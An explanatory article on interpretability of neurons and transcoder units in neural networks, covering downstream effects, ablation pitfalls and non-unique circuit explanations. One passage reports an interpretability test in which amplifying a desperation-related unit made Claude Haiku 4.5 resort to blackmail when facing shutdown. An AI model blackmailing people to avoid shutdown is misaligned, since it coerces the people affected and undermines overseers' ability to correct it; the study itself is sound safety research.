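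Neuron features are much rarer in early layers, however, and they are also rare for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. They took the best transcoder unit for each phrase and checked the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons the figure was close to zero, although it reached 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model with far more neurons. Yet a neuron's activation could very accurately distinguish texts with the phrase from texts without it, so the information was present in neurons that mainly responded to other things. To explain a later neuron that depends on such a phrase, we would need a transcoder unit or a combination of neurons.

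## Does a neuron's function also depend on what it does downstream?

Neurons and transcoder units have connections going out as well as coming in. An upstream explanation covers only the incoming ones, so it explains what makes a neuron active but not what the activation then does to the rest of the network. Take two neurons that receive the same number h, and an output y that depends on both:

s = ReLU(h − 1)
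t = ReLU(h − 1)
y = 3s − 2t

Neurons s and t have the same activation on every input, the same trace and the same top pictures. They differ only in their outgoing weights. If h is 2, setting s to zero lowers y from 1 to −2, while setting t to zero raises it from 1 to 3.

Language models contain somewhat similar neurons. At the end of a transformer, each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector, and multiplying the residual stream by that vector gives the token's logit. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the same vectors therefore shows roughly which tokens' logits the neuron directly raises or lowers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-2 Medium. It found that neurons that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, became increasingly common from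 about halfway through the model. Near the very end, neurons that lower the logits of such a set became much more common.

These suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set whose probability they lower. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate one might label it "a year comes next" and assume that it makes the model more likely to predict a year, when it makes the model less likely to do so. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons with opposite effects together give a better-calibrated prediction.

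Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have distinguished between a neuron's receptive field, which is what it responds to, and its projective field, which is its effect on later neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) similarly notes that some features of a language model may be more like motor neurons, which produce actions, than like concepts.

### The word "the" in materials science

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on the neurons of a one-layer language model. One of the SAE's units is active on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. This seems an oddly specific thing for a small model to detect.

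One reader of the study argued that the unit is better understood as adjusting the next-word prediction. It raises the logits of words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering". These words often follow "the" in materials science papers, so the adjustment is often useful there. The unit also seems to be active on "each" and "with" in similar texts. This fits the reader's account better than it fits a detector of "the", because "each" and "with" can also come before "magnetic".

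The way networks learn supports this argument. Training changes each incoming weight wᵢ in proportion to

−(∂L/∂a) · f′(z) · xᵢ

where L is the model's error, a is the neuron's activation, z is its pre-activation and xᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies. The first factor measures how the activation affects the error, and it depends entirely on what happens downstream. If the neuron had no effect on the output, this factor would be zero and the neuron would never learn to detect anything. An upstream explanation describes the weights that training produced, but the reason for those weights lies partly downstream.

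The argument is strongest in a one-layer model, where the neurons act directly on the logits. A neuron in the middle of a deep network acts largely through later neurons and attention heads, so the tokens whose logits it directly raises may reveal little about its function.

### Do triggers and effects match?

A unit's effect can differ from what activates it, but the two can still be related. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a unit that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war. Together, the trigger and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

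The researchers wrote some descriptions from the inputs that activate a unit and others from the tokens it promotes, then tested both kinds in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. A description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, they amplified the unit while the model containing it wrote text. A judge then tried to pick that text out from two others, written with different units amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

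Each kind of description did better on its own test. For neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the input-based descriptions by Choi and colleagues passed the input test 89.8% of the time, against 71.2% and 74% for two kinds of output-based description. For SAE latents from Gemma 2's residual stream, input-based descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, against 56.5% and 54.9% for the two output-based kinds. The output-based descriptions did much better on the input test than the 50% expected from guessing, so a neuron's effects contain information about what activates it.

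In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how the relationship changes with depth in two Gemma 2 models. For each SAE latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its output vector promotes most. The latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of the listed tokens.

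Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It was active on "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced sentences about hair. Input scores were generally high in the first half of the models, and output scores in the last third.

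Latents in between scored low on both, but they may still have clear roles. Both scores rely on the 20 promoted tokens, so a latent that is active on "Dallas" and passes "Texas" to later layers could score badly on both.

The output score is useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by amplifying or suppressing a unit. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on a steering benchmark after discarding latents with low output scores. Most of this improvement comes from comparing their results with the benchmark's published ones. In their own runs, discarding these latents produced a smaller gain, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

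### Two units for "green"

The tokens a unit promotes can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of informal research notes, describes two transcoder units that are both active on the word "green" and both promote it. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one unit changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

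The two units differ in which later units they connect to. The researchers ranked these connections by TWERA, the correction that favours units that are often active together. The unit that mattered connects to units for colour names in several languages and to one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to units for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, which suggested that it should matter for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second unit changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

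They then put together ten groups of three to five units. The units in each group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but suppressing only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the units in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right unit first, and 1 means it always ranked that unit last.

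| Information about each unit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| These texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| These texts and its downstream units | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, so the top texts barely helped. Downstream units helped more than promoted tokens did, though Anthropic calls the improvement modest. Ten groups is a very small sample, and the researchers chose them because the usual descriptions did not distinguish the units, so typical units may benefit less.

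They also tried the method on several units related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the units had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and it was the only one that, when amplified, made the model resort to blackmail.

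### Contributions at different depths

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines a neuron's triggers and effects in a single number. Its method, CODEC, calculates how much each neuron contributed to the score of the class that an image network chose. A neuron that responds strongly to something irrelevant to the answer has a contribution near zero.

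They calculated contributions for 50,000 images in ResNet-50, using integrated gradients and adding up each neuron's contributions over all positions in the image. Three things changed with depth:

- Fewer neurons accounted for most of the contribution. In every layer tested, contributions were concentrated in fewer neurons than activations were.
- Positive and negative contributions became less closely linked. An early neuron that strongly raised the score in some parts of an image usually also lowered it strongly in others. In later layers, the size of one said much less about the size of the other.
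- Contributions varied in more independent ways from class to class, so it took more dimensions to summarise them.

The second change does not show up in the activations, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. The researchers think early neurons may need both effects because edges and textures in neighbouring parts of an image are strongly related, but they did not test this.

CODEC then trains an SAE on the contributions instead of the activations. Each unit of this SAE, called a mode, is a group of neurons that tend to contribute together. In the middle layers, modes matched image classes better than the units of an SAE trained on activations. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the contributions are to the score of the chosen class, so the gradient brings information about that class into the calculation.

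The intervention results are more convincing. Removing about 2% of the layer's neurons, those with the largest weights in the two modes most closely related to the class "black widow", sharply reduced accuracy on black widows and hardly changed accuracy on other classes. Across all 1,000 classes, choosing which neurons to remove by their contribution worked better than choosing them by activation. Removal was much more effective in the seventh of the network's blocks than in the sixth, and it worked less well in a vision transformer. The modes leave out negative contributions, so they can't show which neurons made an answer less likely.

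### Neurons that amplify, cancel or rescale

Some neurons may not detect anything nameable, and mainly pass on, suppress or rescale signals from elsewhere. One suggestion from 2023 was to find neurons that represent something by checking how close each neuron's output is to a linear function of its inputs. Neurons that recognise features should be nearly linear, unlike neurons that transform the data. A neuron that only passes on a signal would also be nearly linear, but depend mostly on one input.

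This test can easily give the wrong answer. Consider the detector for a wheel with fur, m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and a neuron with a different bias, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the best linear formula for m explains only two thirds of its variation. A linear formula explains all the variation in the second neuron, which is active on every picture and detects nothing. Gurnee and colleagues found the same tendency in real models. The neurons that recurred in models trained from different random starting points usually had clear meanings and were typically inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, which is far from linear.

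Comparing a neuron's input and output weights works better. Suppose a neuron responds to a direction in the residual stream that represents the word "review", and the stream has a value of 2 in that direction. The neuron might add half of what it detects, raising the value to 3, or subtract half, lowering it to 1. The cosine similarity between its input and output vectors is close to 1 in the first case and close to −1 in the second. It is near zero if the neuron writes to an unrelated direction.

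Neurons in current models have two input vectors, a linear one and a gate, which goes through SiLU or a similar function. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* defines six classes of neurons by how similar each input vector is to the output vector. It counts vectors as unrelated if their cosine similarity is between −0.5 and 0.5. Its examples come from the last few layers of the language model OLMo-7B.

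| Class | Output and linear input | Output and gate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Related | Raises "review" where it is already likely |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Raises "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | Opposite | Related | Usually lowers "again" |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Raises "these" where words like "nowadays" are likely |
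| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Raises "when" where words about time are likely |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Raises "there" where a word for a place is likely |

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons belong to the first five classes, as do about half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models studied, the typical neuron writes something similar to its linear input in the early-middle layers and something slightly opposed to it in the last layers. This suggests that earlier neurons build up concepts and later ones remove what isn't needed for the prediction, but the paper did not test this by removing neurons.

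A neuron's weights alone don't determine its effect in every context. The depletion neuron for "again" sometimes reinforces "again" when the word is already weakly present, because its gate function gives small negative values in that case. The examples were also chosen to be easy to interpret. Older models follow a different pattern. In GPT-2, neurons that oppose their own input are mostly in the early layers.

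Rescaling neurons are the clearest case of neurons whose function can only be understood from their downstream effects. Before GPT-2 calculates the logits, it divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. A neuron can add a large vector in a direction that hardly affects any logit directly. This increases the standard deviation, so all the logits shrink. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. The model still prefers the first token, but less confidently.

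In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on six such "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small. They set each neuron to its average activation, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the intervention's effect for the entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found neurons of this kind in several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

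Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, changed what lies downstream by replacing the divisors in GPT-2 Medium with constants, one at a time, and training the model a little more after each change. The same three neurons still stood out as entropy neurons by their weights. Setting them to their averages increased the original model's error but had no effect on the modified model's. Extra training without replacing the divisors also weakened the neurons, so the replacement may not account for the whole difference.

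Other neurons control attention. A head often puts attention it doesn't need elsewhere on the marker at the start of a text, which adds very little to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium that increases a later head's attention to this marker and so reduces the head's output. When they deleted the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the marker and the head's output grew.

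RelP, and the output contributions that ADAG calculates from it, would largely miss both kinds of neuron because RelP holds the normalisation divisors and the attention proportions fixed. Fixing the divisors can cause large errors even for other parts of a model. When Baroni and colleagues did this to estimate the direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the average error was about half the size of the average effect.

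### One cause and many uses

There are good reasons to keep a neuron's causes and effects separate, even though all this might seem to favour a single definition of its function that includes both.

One neuron can have many uses. InceptionV1's curve detectors feed into several kinds of shape detector, each with its own uses. A description of a curve detector that listed all these uses would be very long and would need revising whenever someone found another, but "responds to a curve at this angle" would remain true.

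The two accounts also depend on different parts of the network. If someone changed only the outgoing weights of s in the first example, its activation on every input would stay the same, but its effect on y could disappear or reverse. An upstream explanation would still be correct, while a combined description would now be wrong without showing which half had failed. (In a model that writes text, a changed output can become part of a later input, but this doesn't affect the activation on any given text.)

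Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that placing input-based and output-based descriptions side by side gave good results on both of their tests. The results were consistently worse when they had a language model summarise the two in a single description.

Even if we describe a neuron's downstream effects separately from what it responds to, we still need that description to judge whether the neuron plays a single causal role, which is one of the criteria for calling it monosemantic. We also need it to predict what will happen if someone removes or amplifies the neuron.

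## How can an upstream explanation be wrong?

Removing neurons is also the usual way to check an upstream explanation. If someone says that a neuron is active because of two upstream neurons, we can set either of them to zero and see how the neuron's activation changes. Some explanations fail this check, and the check itself is sometimes misleading.

### Neurons that matter only together

On a picture of a wheel alone, the wheel detector g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and both of its upstream neurons have an activation of 1. Removing h₁ lowers g to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, a drop of 1, and removing h₂ instead has the same effect. Removing both neurons also lowers g by 1, not 2, because removing either one already brings g to zero. The separate drops are therefore not shares of g's activation.

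g needs both h₁ and h₂, so there is no correct answer to how much of it comes from each. A trace gives +1 for each neuron and −1 for the bias, which add up correctly. But a diagram that shows only the two neurons' scores would look the same for ReLU(h₁ + h₂), which either neuron can activate alone.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Take a neuron u with an intermediate neuron r:

r = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)
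u = ReLU(1 − r)

On the same picture, r is 0 and u is 1. Either upstream neuron alone keeps r at zero, so removing one of them has no effect on u. Someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A trace leads to the same wrong conclusion, because r is inactive and passes back a gradient of zero.

Testing every combination shows the difference:

| Upstream neurons left in place | g | u |
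|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ only | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

We can summarise each column by adding the first and last values and subtracting the two in the middle. The result is 1 for g, whose inputs work only together, and −1 for u, whose inputs can replace each other. A single score for each upstream neuron can't capture this difference. For example, if we remove the neurons in both possible orders and average the drop that each one causes, h₁ and h₂ each score a half for both g and u.

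Testing every combination of neurons is feasible only for small sets, because n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but nobody could test all 2²⁵⁷ combinations of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit.

It takes less computation to remove neurons one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal does the most further damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this in AlexNet, an image classifier. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units made almost no difference. This method finds groups whose importance single removals would understate, but it could still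 miss the inputs to u, because removing either one first does little damage.

Language models can also compensate for a removal, a behavior that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. If we remove an upstream neuron and the target barely changes, the neurons in between may have compensated. We can separate the direct effect from this compensation by holding those neurons at their original activations.

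### Explanations that hold for one input

A trace treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, which may be wrong for a different input. In the two-pixel network, tracing an image with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 gives the formula C = p − q. If we swap the two brightnesses and keep the same multipliers, the formula gives −0.7, but the real activation is 0.7. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that gradient scores are inherently local even when researchers combine them over many inputs.

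*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how often the same neurons recur within a task. It traced 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, in five language models. For each example it selected the 10% of neurons with the highest scores, and it defined the task's circuit as the neurons selected in at least half of the examples. With RelP, this shared circuit covered only 4.5% of the neurons selected for a typical example. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78.4%.

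Part of the gap may come from the 10% cut-off. In these models it selects at least 20,000 neurons per example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject-verb agreement, so most of the selected neurons may be making tiny contributions that vary at random. But neurons also recurred much less than larger components when the cut-off was 1%. On 200 new examples of each task, removing the few neurons that did recur generally did more damage than removing an equal number of random neurons. The exceptions were a task about evaluating logical expressions, where removing the shared neurons did little extra damage, and a task about working out which of two people receives an object, where it had no effect on accuracy.

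Small changes to the examples can alter the result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with others that mean the same thing can produce a substantially different circuit.

We can check an explanation by testing it on inputs other than the ones we used to find it. For a single neuron, this means predicting its activation on new inputs and how far that activation will fall if we remove the upstream neurons named in the explanation. The choice of new inputs matters more than their number. If we traced g on pictures of wheels, a thousand more of them would all fit the explanation that g is active because of a wheel, but one picture of fur and a clock would refute it. Likewise, sentences with an added adverb revealed where the grammar circuit in Pythia-1B stopped working.

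### What to put in place of a neuron

"Removing" a neuron means replacing its activation with something else, and the result can depend entirely on the replacement. Take the wheel picture again and replace only h₁:

| Replacement for h₁ | New value of g |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Average of h₁, if all eight combinations of features are equally common | 1 |
| Average of h₁, if each feature independently appears in 1% of pictures | 0.02 |
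| Value from a random picture, if all eight combinations are equally common | 0, 1 or 2 |

According to the first row, g depends completely on h₁. According to the second, it doesn't depend on h₁ at all, because the average of h₁ is 1, the same as its value on this picture. The third row uses the same network and method as the second, but a different mix of pictures. In the last row, g averages 1, so there is no drop on average, even though half the random pictures change g.

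Each way of replacing an activation tests something slightly different. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on another input, deletes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. This is useful for studying one narrow task because it leaves general grammar processing intact. Setting the activation to zero also deletes the information that the inputs share.

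A replacement can also add false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Setting h₁ to zero on the wheel picture makes h₁ 0 and h₂ 1, the same values a clock produces. This deletes what h₁ contributed, but it also gives the rest of the network the values for a clock. On a picture with all three features, setting h₁ to zero leaves h₂ at 2, a combination that no picture can produce. Replacing h₁ with its average can cause the same problem, since no picture gives h₁ a value of 0.02. *The Hydra Effect* considers values from other inputs probably the most principled choice, because they occur naturally. But they may not occur together with the rest of the network's activations.

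Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. They reason that any further damage from another replacement must come from spoofing, since a constant already deletes everything the component conveys about the input. For the typical attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as setting the output to zero and 33.0% as much as using its average. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, but the size of the difference suggests that the usual methods mostly measure spoofing.

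How much the choice of replacement value matters seems to vary. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the accuracy drops from using zeros and from using averages had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.86 for neuron circuits. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that averages did significantly more damage than zeros in a small image classifier. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zeros and values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons in a language model. An explanation is more convincing if it holds up under two or three kinds of replacement rather than only one.

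### More than one explanation

More than one explanation can pass all of these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this with simple logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check for "a or b" and rule out "a and b", or it could check separately for "a without b" and "b without a".

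The researchers looked for parts of the network that reproduced the outputs perfectly on their own, and found 85 such circuits. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical operations in 535.8 ways on average, for about 45,500 interpretations in all. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 such mappings. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

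This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the single algorithm in a network. But the paper suggests that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it.

Later papers have examined whether the problem extends to real language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly identical results, and a small difference doesn't change the model's answer if that answer scores well above the alternatives. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not how often researchers would find them.

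*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is encouraging for the high-confidence cases, but the search could have missed alternatives that use neurons outside the group.

Two further papers disagree about whether different circuits are different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable, and concluded that they were versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both results could be right, because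 one paper changed the inputs and the other changed the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also compared methods, and found that RelP and a method based on integrated gradients produced neuron circuits for the same task that shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

Separately trained networks can also behave identically but differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* trained 30 small networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were always right. The smallest set of units that carried the answer, as judged by swapping activations between inputs, had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation of a neuron in one network may therefore not apply to its counterpart in another.

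The problem is milder for a single neuron. Its pre-activation is a sum, and on a given input there is only one correct list of the terms. We have a choice only when we shorten the list. Suppose ten upstream neurons each contribute 1 and the bias is −6. The pre-activation is 4, and any seven of the ten are enough to keep the neuron active. There are 120 ways to pick seven, and each would pass a test that removed the other three. A short explanation that names seven neurons should therefore state that any other seven would also work.

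### Selective neurons that hardly matter

A well-known 2018 result suggested that the upstream neurons with the clearest labels may not matter much, so an explanation built from them could be wrong.

Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit in three image classifiers was for one class of image:

selectivity = (m − r)/(m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero and measured the damage. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, although this came mostly from the early layers. In *Understanding deep learning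 through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

Zhou and colleagues replied within months that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it helps predict the largest drop on any single class.

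That relationship is not strong either. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant. The class that suffers most out of 365 will also look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. The better evidence is that the classes that suffered most were the ones we would expect from the images that activate the unit.

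Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found a likely reason for the weak correlations. They sorted the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups, by how selective and how active the units were, and removed one group at a time. Removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In two of the networks, few other groups mattered. Activity matters because setting a neuron to zero changes little if it was already close to zero, however selective it is.

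In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective units by penalising selectivity during training. In one network they reduced it by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. So networks can learn to manage without selective units, but a network trained without the penalty may still use the ones it has. Timing may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing selective neurons did more harm early in training than later.

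Some of these neurons may have looked unimportant only because others could replace them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes work in which removing units one at a time showed no benefit from selectivity, but removing many together showed a mild benefit. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the difference to redundancy.

Researchers should choose the neurons in an upstream explanation by their effect on the target neuron, and label them afterwards. Suppose a car neuron has one upstream neuron that responds only to wheels and another that responds to wheels, clocks and coins. The first gives a neater explanation, but that explanation is wrong if removing the first neuron barely changes the car neuron's response to pictures of cars, while removing the second changes it noticeably.

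### What to report about one neuron

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports. They sort claims into three levels, and evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. We can apply these levels to a car neuron and an upstream wheel neuron. The first-level claim is that the two tend to be active together. The second-level claim is that setting the wheel neuron to zero lowers the car neuron's activation, on average, over a set of pictures. The third-level claim is that the car neuron would have been inactive on a particular picture without the wheel neuron.

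They think third-level claims are largely impossible to verify without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for a single neuron, because we can run the same picture again with that neuron's activation changed. But they are right that the answer depends on what we hold fixed and, as h₁ shows, on what we replace the activation with.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Language models rated the claims, and when eight models repeated the rating with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so the exact share is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measured wording and does not show that the findings were wrong.

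They end with a checklist for authors. For a claim about one deeper neuron, it comes to roughly this:

- **The quantity.** Is the claim about the neuron's activation, its pre-activation or the model's output?
- **The evidence.** Did the researchers only observe that neurons were active together, or did they intervene? If they intervened, which neurons did they change, alone or in groups, and what did they put in their place?
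- **The alternatives.** Which other upstream neurons could account for the same activation, and did anyone test them?
- **The robustness.** Does the result survive a different replacement, a different tracing method and new inputs?
- **The scope.** Which model and which kinds of input does the claim cover?

A claim about g that met this standard would be modest. On a picture of a wheel alone, setting either h₁ or h₂ to zero makes g inactive. But replacing h₁ with its average may have no effect, depending on the mix of pictures used to compute that average.
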